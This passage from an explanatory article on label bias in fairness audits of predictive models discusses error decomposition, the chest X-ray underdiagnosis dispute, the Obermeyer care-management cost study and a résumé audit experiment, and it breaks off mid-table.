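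A cut-off can widen the gap between groups even when the scores are accurate. If everyone in one group had a 51% risk and everyone in the other had a 49% risk, a cut-off at 50% would flag all of the first group and none of the second. Auditors should therefore compare average scores as well as flags. If a score meets the strict version of calibration by group, its average in each group equals the recorded base rate, so the scores add nothing to the recorded gap but carry over all of the label bias in it.

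Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their measure assumes the true labels are known, and they warn against using it to declare a criminal risk tool fair. In world 2 of the hospital example, where the groups are equally ill, the measure is negative even though the classifier, for no medical reason, flags fewer people in group B.

### Splitting the error into bias, variance and noise

Amplification concerns how many people the classifier flags. A classifier can also make more mistakes in one group because it is too simple, because it had too few examples, or because the available information does not determine the outcome. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into three parts to separate these causes:

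- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same information about each person.
- Bias is the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with label bias.
- Variance is the amount by which predictions change when the developer trains the model on a different sample.

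Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms have a diagnosis. The best possible score for them is 0.3, and its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the noise. Suppose a developer then trains a model on each of many samples, and half of the models give these patients a score of 0.4 and half give them 0.6. The average score is 0.5, so the bias is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The total error is the sum of the noise, bias and variance, or 0.26.

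The gap between two groups splits in the same way:

Gap in error = (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)

(For yes-or-no mistakes the terms need weights, because a prediction that changes between samples is sometimes right when the typical one is wrong.)

Each part has a different remedy. A more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, and more training examples, especially from the group with more errors, can reduce a difference in variance. To reduce a difference in noise, developers need to measure something new about people. Without that, they can equalise the errors only by making predictions worse than they could be.

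Variance is easy to estimate by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise is much harder to estimate because nobody has the best possible predictor to compare with. Chen and colleagues use approximate bounds, and they also plot each group's error as the training set grows and extrapolate the curves. If the gap between the groups' errors is heading towards zero, the model needs more data.

In a test on the Adult income data, the model wrongly predicted low incomes for 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. With unlimited data, the estimated gaps would still be about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. By one estimate, the noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so even the best predictor would probably make more mistakes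 about men. The false negative gap was largest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. More detailed job categories might reduce that gap.

In another test, a model predicted deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, about 11% and 10%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Hospitals rarely record a death wrongly, so label bias probably doesn't explain these gaps.

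This method needs more caution with most other labels. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their work, and their best possible predictor is the one that best predicts the recorded label. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with unusual symptoms are ill, but doctors diagnose only 6. The best predictor of diagnosis calls all 100 healthy. It makes 6 mistakes when judged against the diagnoses, so the noise is 6%, but 60 when judged against the illness. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers commonly call the noise term "label bias", but in this case severe label bias makes the noise look low.

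### Which gaps to expect from the best possible predictor

An unequal result does not show that a model is defective if even the best predictor performs unequally. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when to expect this by drawing causal diagrams linking a person's features X, label Y and group. In some diagrams the features influence the outcome, as education influences income, while in others the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces shadows on an X-ray.

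The table covers the four simplest diagrams and describes the best predictor that is given a person's features but not their group. "Matching" means reweighting people so that the groups have the same mix of features, labels or scores.

| Diagram | What differs between the groups | Calibrated by group? | Equalised odds? | What removes the performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (features influence outcome) | How common each set of features is | Yes | Not in general | Matching on features or score |
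| Outcome shift (features influence outcome) | The chance of a positive label for people with the same features | Not in general | Not in general | None of these kinds of matching, in general |
| Label shift (outcome produces features) | The base rate | Not in general | Yes | Matching on the label |
| Presentation shift (outcome produces features) | The features of people with the same label | Not in general | Not in general | None of these kinds of matching, in general |

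None of the diagrams guarantees equal performance on every metric. If the predictor also uses the group, it is calibrated by group under all four diagrams, but none of them guarantees equalised odds any longer. Matching on the score then removes the gap.

The court described earlier, which knew every defendant's exact risk, illustrates covariate shift. High-risk people made up half of the younger defendants and a fifth of the older ones, and the false positive rates were 31% and 10%. Counting each high-risk older defendant as 2.5 people and each low-risk one as 0.625 gives the older group the same mix of risks as the younger group. Among older defendants who did not reoffend, the 80 whom the court flagged then count as 200, and the 720 it did not flag count as 450. The older group's false positive rate becomes 200/650, or 31%, the same as for younger defendants, so the difference in the mix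 of risks accounts for the whole gap.

Pfohl and colleagues call this controlled evaluation. They reweight the whole population to resemble each group in turn, then calculate:

T_g = metric in group g − metric in the population reweighted to resemble g

If T_g is close to zero, the quantity used for matching can explain the group's different performance. The calculation also tests for conditional independence, which holds when group membership adds no information about the label once that quantity is known. Matching on the score tests for calibration by group. For a model that uses only the matched features, matching on features tests whether people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in every group. They do under covariate shift, but not in the other diagrams.

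An auditor can get more evidence by training one model with the group as an input and another without it. Pfohl and colleagues did this with American census data. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, and matching people on their features generally did not explain the gaps between groups. Race and ethnicity helped less in predicting income, and features explained more of the gaps.

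A model can pass these tests and still fit the data badly. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores the group will perform equally across groups after matching on features. An auditor therefore needs to check the fit separately, for example with the learning curves that Chen and colleagues use.

Label bias is a more serious problem. Even if people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill in both groups, missed diagnoses in B produce the pattern of outcome shift, just as a real difference in risk would. Pfohl and colleagues assume unbiased observations in their main analysis but warn that measurement bias can cause errors that nobody can detect in the data without knowing how the bias arose.

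Matching also requires people in different groups to have similar features. A model can distinguish men's chest X-rays from women's almost perfectly, so there are few similar images to compare. When groups are this easy to separate, the best predictor appears calibrated by group, and features appear to explain any gap in performance, whichever diagram is correct.

### The chest X-ray dispute

Chest X-rays were the subject of a prominent dispute over whether a disparity came from the model or its data. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also combined all three, for a total of 707,626 images. Software had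 extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports.

The study focused on the label "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive is therefore someone with a recorded disease whom the classifier called healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, false positives were more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but very few test images came from the over-80 group.

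In groups where the classifier more often labelled diseased people as healthy, it tended to label fewer healthy people as diseased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random mistakes would have made both errors more common, so the pattern was "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". Doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, and the researchers concluded that the classifiers were amplifying that bias. They acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and were not an unbiased ground truth.

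The inference from the two error rates is too strong. In the court example, the false negative rate is 14% for younger defendants (50 of 350 reoffenders) and 40% for older ones (80 of 200). The younger group has more false positives and fewer false negatives even though the court knew every risk exactly. A higher base rate and a single cut-off are enough to produce this pattern.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raised this possibility for the X-rays. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% and 21% of those under 40. They expected such differences to contribute to the high false positive rates among young patients. They distinguished three problems with the data:

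- Population shift: groups differ in characteristics such as age.
- Prevalence shift: diseases are more common in some groups.
- Annotation shift: their name for label bias, as when doctors underdiagnose some groups.

Population and prevalence shift can leave the link between image and disease unchanged, so developers can correct for these shifts by reweighting the data or adjusting cut-offs. Under annotation shift, annotators may label the same shadow as disease in one group and "no finding" in another. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabeling the images is the best remedy, and perhaps the only one.

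Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the classifiers were fair, but objected mainly to the test data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had randomly split each image collection into training and test sets, so both sets contained the same label bias. A classifier that had learned to underdiagnose a group might therefore show no disparity, while a fair classifier might show one because it detected disease missing from the labels.

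A fair classifier of that kind would seem to find too much disease in an underdiagnosed group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite, so differences in prevalence are a better alternative explanation for their result.

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a separate objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounding factor is related to both the group and the result, so it can make the group itself appear responsible for the result. Age can confound a comparison of insurance types, for example, because most people on Medicare, a US public insurance programme, are 65 or over. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare patients out of their insurance comparison for this reason.

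The original authors replied in the same journal. According to *Diagnosis*, a news article in The Pathologist (Lee, 2022), they agreed with several points about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data, and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. They maintained that their findings were important because the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such systems on patients. This claim about the data can be true whether or not the classifiers amplified those biases.

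For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) then had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The label was right for only 64.1% of them. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. The classifiers also performed worst on older patients, so poor labels may explain part of the gap in performance between age groups.

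The check provides limited reassurance about sex and ethnicity. With about 600 reports for each sex, it could easily miss a real difference of up to about 5 points. The radiologist who did the check read only the reports, and so could find the software's mistakes but not disease that the first radiologist had overlooked in the image. The check covered only reports labeled "no finding", so it does not show how often the software recorded a disease that was not there.

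Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues reproduced the earlier result that, at a fixed cut-off, the classifier missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients. But they found no significant difference between the two groups in calibration error or in how well the classifier ranked patients. This suggests that the cut-off and the mix of patients account for at least some of the disparity, though calibration measured against such poor labels is limited evidence.

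In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) instead changed the test data. For collapsed lungs, classifiers worked better on men in the NIH collection, whatever the share of women in the training data, but better on women in CheXpert. The researchers then trained classifiers on each collection and tested them on both. Large gaps between men and women appeared only on NIH test images, even when the classifiers were trained on CheXpert. Something about the NIH test images, patients or labels therefore seems to cause the gap. Breast tissue obscuring the lungs is probably not the cause, because cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image did not close the gap.

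Weng and colleagues also found signs of wrong labels. Many patients had several X-rays, and the researchers used one per patient. Classifiers scored considerably better when the researchers chose, where possible, an image with a recorded disease rather than choosing at random. The researchers took this as evidence that many "no finding" images came from sick patients. The software could wrongly label an image "no finding" when a radiologist wrote "no change from previous" about someone whose earlier X-ray had shown disease.

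Label errors can also be false positives. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia" but that the software labelled as pneumonia. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample for the paper disagreed with many labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

Researchers still use these labels to test newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model that learns from both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's false positive rates for "no finding" differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more false positives again had fewer false negatives. Without better labels and an adjustment for prevalence, these results are open to the same objections as the 2021 study.

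### When the classifier adds nothing

A classifier that adds no bias of its own may still reproduce the bias in its labels. Suppose a classifier in world 2 matched every diagnosis, flagging 400 people in group A and 300 in group B. Measured against the records, it would show no errors and no bias amplification. But it would find all of A's ill patients and only three-quarters of B's, because it would miss the same 100 people the doctors missed. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn that evaluating a model against a proxy label can hide serious unfairness in this way.

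Explanation tools, which estimate which inputs most influenced a model's predictions, have the same weakness. Auditors sometimes use them to look for the cause of a disparity. Suppose doctors diagnose the illness when patients have chest pain but often miss it when the main symptom is tiredness, as it more often is in group B. A classifier trained on the diagnoses will rely on chest pain, and the tool will correctly rank chest pain first and tiredness near the bottom. An auditor might conclude that the classifier uses sensible medical evidence and that tiredness has little to do with the illness.

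Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025), in *Medicine After Death*, compared two sets of labels for COMPAS data, one they describe as highly biased and one widely accepted as a proxy for the real outcome. Explanation tools picked out different features as important depending on which labels the model was trained on. The biased labels also led to a wrong diagnosis of algorithmic bias and to the wrong corrections. The comparison shows that explanations depend on the labels, but it doesn't show which features are truly related to offending, because the better labels are still a proxy.

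## Comparing the label with a second measure

A hospital's files usually contain more than diagnoses. They may also include blood test results, emergency visits and bills, and one of these may be closer to the true illness than the recorded label is. An auditor can use it as a second measure, Z, and check the label without asking anyone to label the data again. The check compares people from different groups who have the same score:

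E(Z | S = s, G = A) = E(Z | S = s, G = B)

The test checks calibration by group, using the second measure, Z, in place of the recorded label, Y. If a score passes on Y but fails on Z, people in different groups with the same score have the same average recorded outcome but differ on average in Z. Because Z is closer to what the label is meant to measure, this is a reason to suspect the label.

### Tracing where the label came from

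To choose a second measure, the auditor needs to know how the label could have gone wrong. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe five sources of mismatch between a target and its label:

- Outcome measurement error: the label differs systematically from the target, as when an employer uses managers' reviews to stand in for job performance.
- Intervention effects: an earlier decision changed the outcome. A treatment programme can raise the cost of a patient's care while improving the patient's health, so cost becomes a worse guide to illness.
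- Selective labels: a child welfare agency, for example, sees some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases it chose to investigate.
- Selection bias: in this list, the distortion comes from earlier decisions that depended on people's characteristics.
- Confounding: something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. A social worker may hear a worrying detail on the phone that never enters the file.

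Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when the decision can influence the outcome, as it does in medicine, lending and bail.

When the label is a diagnosis, the auditor can list the steps between getting ill and having the illness recorded. The patient has to notice symptoms and get an appointment, the doctor has to order a test, and somebody has to enter the result. A good second measure doesn't depend on the steps at which the groups might differ.

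Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which the auditor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. Better prediction cannot fix those concerns, so they usually come from the label. When the data contain several plausible outcomes, developers can follow this with "outcome cross-validation", training a model on one outcome and testing it on the others.

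### An algorithm that predicted cost accurately

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known use of a second measure. It examined a commercial tool that selects American patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

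The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which it predicted well for both groups. At the median score, costs that year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

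Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients' health at equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

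The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as problems in the relationship between Black patients and their doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

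To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a selection with no health gap. They replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

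### Why an audit against cost would have passed

Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $8,000 on patients in group B, who get fewer appointments and operations. A perfect predictor of cost gives the same score to an A patient with four conditions and a B patient with five, because each will cost $40,000. An auditor who compares predicted and actual cost finds no error. Models that predict cost more accurately also reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

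Comparing selection rates, the usual alternative, would also have misled the auditor. Black patients made up about 12% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the tool appeared to favour them. But they were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the tool selected fewer of them than their health would justify.

Doctors reviewing the referrals did little to correct this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

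The study depends on illness being the right target. A health system could reply that its programme exists partly to save money, so cost is what it wants to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but point out that these programmes increase spending on primary care and save money mainly by preventing emergencies. They also note that health systems assume the sickest patients benefit most, which the study does not test.

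### What happened when the label changed

The researchers trained three new models on the same data, each with a different label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
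| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients the model ranked highest. These patients accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs, so even an organisation concerned mainly with emergencies would have lost little by switching.

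The 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulated 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, but a real model has to predict them from the previous year's data.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined health with cost, keeping the other parts of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (Where no better label exists, leaving out some of the inputs can also help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found with a synthetic version of the hospital's data.)

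### Diagnoses and blood tests

The care-management tool did not use race, and that omission might seem to explain the gap. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of leaving out race from the effect of a biased label. It uses an American health survey with two measures of diabetes: whether a doctor had ever diagnosed it, and a blood test given to everyone in the survey. The sample included 18,000 adults up to age 70.

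The researchers first trained a model on a combined label, which counted people as diabetic if they had a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model used age and body mass index but not race or ethnicity. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 0.5% of white people and 1.6% of Asian people actually had diabetes. The fault was in the model, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs removed the discrepancy without changing the label.

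They then trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, this time including race and ethnicity as inputs. Compared with the combined label, its risk estimates were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The likely explanation is that doctors miss a larger share of cases in these groups. Leaving out race could not be the cause, because the model included it.

The error matters because patients generally benefit from diabetes screening when their risk is above 1.5%. Someone whose true risk is 2% but whose estimated risk is 1.2% would not get a test.

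An auditor should not assume that the same bias exists elsewhere. The ONS survey in England, described earlier, found that the percentage undiagnosed was similar across the ethnic groups it compared.

The results from the two American datasets suggest how to read a pair of tests, provided that the second measure is sound.

| At equal scores, do the groups match on the label? | Do they match on the second measure? | Likely explanation |
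|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No sign of bias in the label or the model |
| Yes | No | Label bias, which the model has reproduced |
| No | Yes | Label bias, which the model has avoided |
| No | No | Model bias, label bias or both |

The care-management tool belongs in the second row. In the third row, an auditor who looked only at the label would blame a model that treated the groups equally.

Many datasets contain no blood tests. For these, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, recommend modeling how the label arises and using outside research to supply the missing information. Their diabetes model gives each person an unobserved level of severity. Anyone above zero has the disease, but a doctor diagnoses it only above a further threshold, which is higher for people without health insurance.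 The diagnoses alone cannot determine these thresholds, so the model also uses public health studies of how common diabetes is. When little outside information is available, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard advise a sensitivity analysis of the thresholds.

### Comparing how easily a model learns each label

Obermeyer and colleagues knew which alternative to cost they wanted to test. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a method called AEquity for choosing among several candidate labels using a small sample. It works as follows:

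1. Draw a sample with equal numbers from each group and attach every candidate label.
2. Take the people in one group who have a particular label, such as "high cost". Train an autoencoder on their data. This is a model that compresses each person's data and then tries to reconstruct it.
3. Repeat the training with more and more people, and fit a curve to the reconstruction error.
4. From the curvature, calculate a value called AEq, which estimates on a logarithmic scale how many examples the model needs. A higher value means that the group is harder to learn.
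5. Compare AEq between the groups for each label, and prefer the label with the smallest difference.

The researchers tested AEquity on the care-management problem with 1,024 records, about 3% of those available. Among high-risk patients, the difference in AEq between Black and white patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost. AEq uses base-2 logarithms, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The results therefore supported the same label as the original study. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed on all three labels, though least on chronic conditions.

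In a second test, the researchers used data on 400 people from an American health survey to compare death within one year with death within longer periods. The difference in AEq between Black and white people was 1.00 for one-year mortality and 0.60 for five-year mortality, which was the smallest difference for any period they tried. They concluded that five-year mortality was the least biased label.

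That conclusion shows a weakness in the method. Records of whether someone has died are about as reliable as labels can be, so recording errors probably did not cause a twofold difference in the number of examples needed. The Black and white people who died within a year may have differed in age or illness. AEquity measures how varied the people with a given label are, and this variation can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to label bias.

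The method assumes that, with a good label, the positive cases in each group are about equally easy to learn. This assumption can fail in the earlier example, where doctors recognise the illness from chest pain but often miss it in tired patients, who are more common in group B. The diagnosed patients in both groups mostly have chest pain and look alike, so the difference in AEq between the groups could be small. A blood test would also find B's tired patients, making B's positive cases more varied and the difference larger. AEquity could then rate the biased diagnoses as a better label than the accurate blood test.

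AEquity also helps decide whose data to collect by comparing each group's AEq with the value for the groups combined. If the combined value is at or below that of the better-represented group, the researchers recommend balanced sampling. If it is higher, they recommend concentrating on the group that is harder to learn. In a test on chest X-rays, they used data from 512 Black and 512 white patients to plan a collection of 30,000 samples. The gap in AUC between Black and white patients fell by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For lung consolidation, which had the smallest reduction, the AUC fell for both groups. This test did not concern label bias, because the researchers had no better X-ray labels for comparison.

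The diagnosis of the survey data is less convincing. Gulamali and colleagues report that the combined AEq was significantly higher than that of either group, but they give the same value, 7.00, for the combined data and for white people. They acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify why groups differ, and that an auditor who finds a distorted label still needs a better one.

### When both measures have the same bias

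The second measure can be biased too. Chronic conditions enter a hospital's records only after somebody diagnoses them, so a patient who has trouble seeing a doctor may have both lower costs and fewer recorded illnesses.

The hospital described earlier spends $10,000 per condition on group A and $8,000 on group B. At a certain score, A patients have four conditions and B patients have five. Suppose the records list all of A's conditions but only some of B's.

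| Share of B's conditions in the records | Recorded conditions in A | Recorded conditions in B | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 5.0 | B is sicker, by the correct amount |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.5 | B is sicker, but by half the true amount |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | The groups are equally ill |
| 70% | 4.0 | 3.5 | B is healthier |

More generally, suppose spending per condition on B is a times that on A, and B's illness records are b times as complete as A's. At equal predicted cost, B has 1/a times as much illness as A, but b/a times as much recorded illness. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.9, B has 25% more illness than A but only 12.5% more recorded illness.

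If both measures understate illness in group B, but the second measure still shows B as sicker at equal scores, that is evidence of label bias, and the true gap is larger than the recorded one. Finding no gap does not rule out label bias, because the two biases may have cancelled out. A gap in the other direction is no more reliable, since it also appears when the second measure is the more biased of the two.

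Under-recording of Black patients' illness would strengthen the main result on care management. If the records captured Black patients' chronic conditions only 90% as completely as white patients', the 4.8 conditions recorded for Black patients at the 97th percentile would correspond to about 5.3, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The records would have to overstate Black patients' illness by 26% relative to white patients' to account for the whole recorded gap. The hospital's figures on access are mixed, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9) but more emergency visits and hospital stays. The laboratory results make overstatement unlikely, since a blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's opinion. But someone still has to order the test, so these results are less informative about people who rarely see a doctor.

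The 84% improvement is less certain because it counts only recorded conditions. Suppose a new model were perfectly calibrated on those conditions, but the records were only 90% as complete for Black patients as for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients would still have about 11% more conditions (1/0.9), and a check against the same records would show no gap.

The care programme could also have distorted the comparison. If it quickly improved the health of the people it enrolled, their later test results would understate how ill they had been when the hospital selected them. Guerdan and colleagues list this as the intervention effect. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several analyses to rule out a large effect.

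A common method of counting hidden positives also fails when bias is shared. In world 2 of the hospital example, 400 people in group B are ill and 300 have a diagnosis. Suppose laboratory records also identify 300 of the 400, and neither source contains false positives. If the two sources miss people independently, about 225 people will appear in both (400 × 0.75 × 0.75). An analyst who knows only the three counts can recover the true total, because 300 × 300/225 = 400. But if both sources miss the same 100 people because those people never visit the hospital, all 300 will appear in both. The calculation then gives 300 × 300/300 = 300, and the analyst wrongly concludes that nobody is missing. According to Guerdan and colleagues, latent class analysis, a more general method for combining imperfect measures, also assumes that the measures are independent once the target is known.

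Agreement between two records is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if both depend on the same step. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors diagnose more often in affluent communities because they screen for them more there. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct more screening to people who already get plenty. Comparing the diagnoses with cancer treatment costs would not expose the problem, since treatment follows diagnosis. Deaths from these cancers would depend less on screening, although they also reflect the quality of treatment.

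Criminal records have a similar limitation. Courts often track both rearrest for any offence and rearrest for a violent one. Because both measures require an arrest, comparing them cannot reveal people who reoffend without being arrested, though surveys of offending sometimes can. A risk score that predicts both may therefore seem better supported than it is.

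## Using experiments and random assignment to measure bias in human decisions

An experiment can expose a bias that a second measure misses because it shares that bias with the label. In an experiment, the researcher controls whom the decision makers see. Suppose a researcher invents job applicants, randomly makes some older and some younger, and sends their applications to employers. Apart from chance differences, which shrink as the number of applications grows, the two age groups are equally well qualified. If employers call the younger applicants back more often, the reason must lie with the employers.

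An auditor cannot separate a group's true base rate, p, from the label error rates, m and f, using ordinary records. In the experiment, p is the same for both groups by design, so a gap in the recorded rates must come from m or f and is therefore label bias. The auditor still cannot use the experiment to measure p or to determine whether employers overlooked good older applicants (m) or called back weak younger ones (f).

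### An experiment with 40,208 résumés

Social scientists call this kind of experiment an audit study. It tests human decision makers, whereas a fairness audit tests a classifier. In a large audit study of age discrimination published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. The fictitious applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66 and had comparable skills and experience. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35% less often.

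Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used the results to train classifiers that predict callbacks, as a firm might to automate its screening. They merged the two older groups. Employers had called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (19%) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14%). These counts add up to 38,933 résumés, but the paper prints a total of 38,987. The recorded label Y is whether the employer called the applicant back, and the target Y* is whether an employer who ignored age would have done so.

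A small example in the paper shows how wrong labels can hide a disparity. In this example, a false positive is someone the classifier would call back but whose label is "no callback".

| | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels: no callback | 100 | 100 | |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 30 | 20 | |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Corrected labels: no callback | 120 | 80 | |
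| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 45 | 5 | |
| False positive rate | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |

The correction changes 40 labels. Employers had called back 20 younger applicants because of their age. The classifier flagged 15 of them, and these now count as false positives. Employers had also turned down 20 older applicants because of their age. The classifier flagged 15 of them too, and these no longer count as false positives. The gap triples even though the classifier's predictions stay the same.

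The result depends on which labels change. Suppose the classifier had flagged only 6 of the 20 younger applicants and 4 of the 20 older ones, the same shares as among everyone originally labelled "no callback". The corrected rates would be 36/120 and 16/80, and the gap would still be 0.10.

### Repairing the labels

The experiment establishes that some callbacks depended on age, but not which ones. Sariola and colleagues choose them as follows:

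1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from an applicant's age and other characteristics.
2. For each applicant, predict the chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference, τ, estimates how much being younger helps someone with that résumé.
3. Among younger applicants who got a callback, take the one with the largest τ and change the label to "no callback".
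4. Among older applicants who got no callback, take the one with the smallest τ and change the label to "callback".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both groups have the same callback rate.

Step 4 appears to be reversed. Suppose employers turned down two older applicants. The model gives the first a 12% chance of a callback, which would be 22% if that person were younger, so τ is 0.10. It gives the second a 15% chance at either age, so τ is 0. Age is more likely to be the reason the first applicant got no callback, and according to the paper's text, the method changes the labels "most likely influenced by discrimination". But the printed rule would change the second applicant's label. The 2025 preprint contains the same line, which may be a misprint, and the researchers' released code should show which rule they ran. The difference matters because, as the small example shows, the corrected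 gap depends on whose labels change.

With the counts above, equalising the callback rates means changing about 408 labels in each group, together 2% of all labels, and leaves both groups at 15.6%. This assumes that employers without age bias would make the same total number of callbacks. They might instead call back older applicants at the rate they now call back younger ones. In that case, about 1,190 older applicants who got no callback should have had one, and no younger applicant should lose one. The experiment measures only the gap between the groups, so it is consistent with both possibilities.

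### One classifier, two verdicts

The researchers then tested a common method for making classifiers fairer, which randomly deletes older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. In testing, each classifier flagged the 16% of applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback. The table gives the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means the classifier favours younger applicants.

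| Data and type of classifier | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, random forest | −0.031 | 0.042 |
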